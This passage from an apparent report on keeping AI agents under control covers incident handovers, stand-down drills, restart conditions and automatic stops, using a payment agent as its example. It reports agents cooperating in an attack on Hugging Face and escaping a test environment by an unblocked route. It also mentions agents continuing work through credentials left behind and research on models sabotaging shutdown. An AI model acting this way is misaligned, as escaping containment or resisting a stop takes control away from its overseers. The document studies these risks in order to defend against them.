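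The last item makes a failed handover visible. Suppose Priya offers Tom control of the incident at 18:05 and he hasn't accepted by 18:15. Software can find the incomplete record and page Priya, who is still in charge. Without the record, they might not notice the problem until a supplier calls on Monday.

The survey sets out engineering principles but doesn't test this one. The closest evidence is the I-PASS study of hospital handovers, which couldn't isolate the effect of any one step.

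A record takes less than a minute to complete, but Tom can click "accept" without reading anything. The company could then use his click to blame him for whatever follows. The record should include what Priya told him, what he said he would do next and how much time he had, so that an investigator could see whether he had been in a position to take over.

### Stand-down drills

A company may believe it has stopped an agent when part of the agent is still working. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. But obedience isn't enough if the agent can still use its tools after being told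 to stop.

The payment company could run a drill against a test copy of the bank's system:

1. Start the agent with one sub-agent and a payment scheduled for the next morning.
2. Ask the on-call engineer, without warning, to stop everything.
3. Time how long requests keep reaching the test bank.
4. Try each of the agent's old credentials.
5. Check the next morning whether the scheduled payment went out.

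Groups of agents need a separate drill. The article cites the OpenAI agents that cooperated in attacking Hugging Face. In a group drill, testers could stop one agent and check whether another continues its work, using notes or access keys that the first one left behind.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper". A drill can show how long the replacement takes. A drill might also have helped OpenAI, which in July overlooked one version of the model it was trying to shut down and found it only days later.

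Neither source gives results from drills. Researchers have tested whether models sabotage a shutdown, but those tests don't show whether an engineer working at night can find every scheduled job.

Drills use staff time, and on a live system they interrupt work. A test copy avoids the interruption but includes only the connections that someone remembered to copy. Forgotten connections are the most likely to stay active after a real stop, so the company should occasionally run a drill on the live agent on a quiet day.

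### Conditions for a restart

People who want an agent back at work can easily mistake a plausible repair for a successful one. Written conditions make the approver ask for evidence before agreeing to a restart. For the payment agent, they could require:

- a cause that explains everything staff observed
- a test that shows the fault before the repair and no longer shows it afterwards
- a finished reconciliation, including any payments people made by hand
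- a fresh decision about what the agent may do, signed by the approver

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives similar advice for robots. Staff should preserve the evidence, look for organisational as well as technical causes, and check that the correction works before returning the robot to service. They should also limit how many times the robot can try to recover by itself.

The test has to check whether agents can get out by any route. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, it had removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents then got out another way. Testing only the old route would have found no problem, but a broader test might have revealed the new one. OpenAI has since said it is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly.

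The audit formula also shows how many invoices a test needs. If the fault affects one invoice in 100, a trial on 20 old invoices has an 82% chance of missing it, while a trial on 300 has about a 5% chance. Old invoices are free to use, so there is little reason to test only 20.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic has set conditions of this kind, which its outside testing partners must now meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It is too early to know whether this will prevent another incident.

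Finding the cause of a failure before restarting the agent takes time, and sometimes nobody finds it. If the rules forbid a restart without a cause, somebody will eventually sign a form that gives an unconfirmed one, such as "configuration error". It would be better to let the approver record the cause as unknown and restart the agent with less power. A payment agent, for example, could handle only small invoices from suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for a year, with a clerk approving each payment until a set review date.

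### Stopping when nobody responds

OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on people answering a page. If nobody answers, an automatic stop can still halt the agent. It can't detect a failure that raises no alert, but when there is an alert, it prevents the failure from continuing just because the clerk is asleep or in a meeting.

False alarms are the main cost of stopping the agent automatically. Suppose monitoring software sends the clerk 108 alerts a month about the payment agent, of which eight are real, and she leaves one in ten unanswered. A rule that stops the agent whenever an alert goes unanswered would stop it about 11 times a month, ten of them for false alarms. If each needless stop costs $200 in delays and checking, the rule costs about $2,000 a month. It would also stop the agent for an average of 0.8 real frauds a month. If each fraud costs $20,000, those stops could save up to $16,000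 a month, provided somebody recognises the fraud before restarting the agent.

If more sensitive software raised 508 alerts a month, nine of them real, the clerk might leave 30% unanswered. The rule would then cause about 150 needless stops a month, or seven every working day. The expected savings would still exceed the cost at these invented prices, but the staff could hardly use the agent.

They would probably respond by lengthening the timer or raising the threshold for an alert. Uber made a similar trade-off with its test car's one-second delay before braking. Each change may be reasonable, but after several the rule may no longer protect anyone. Someone outside the team should therefore have to approve any such change, and should see how many stops were false and how many were real.

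Stopping only the affected work would also reduce the pressure to weaken the rule. If nobody answers an alert about one payment, the software can hold that payment and let the agent continue with the others. It would stop the agent entirely only if an alert cast doubt on all the agent's work, such as an alert about an attempt to use credentials it shouldn't have.
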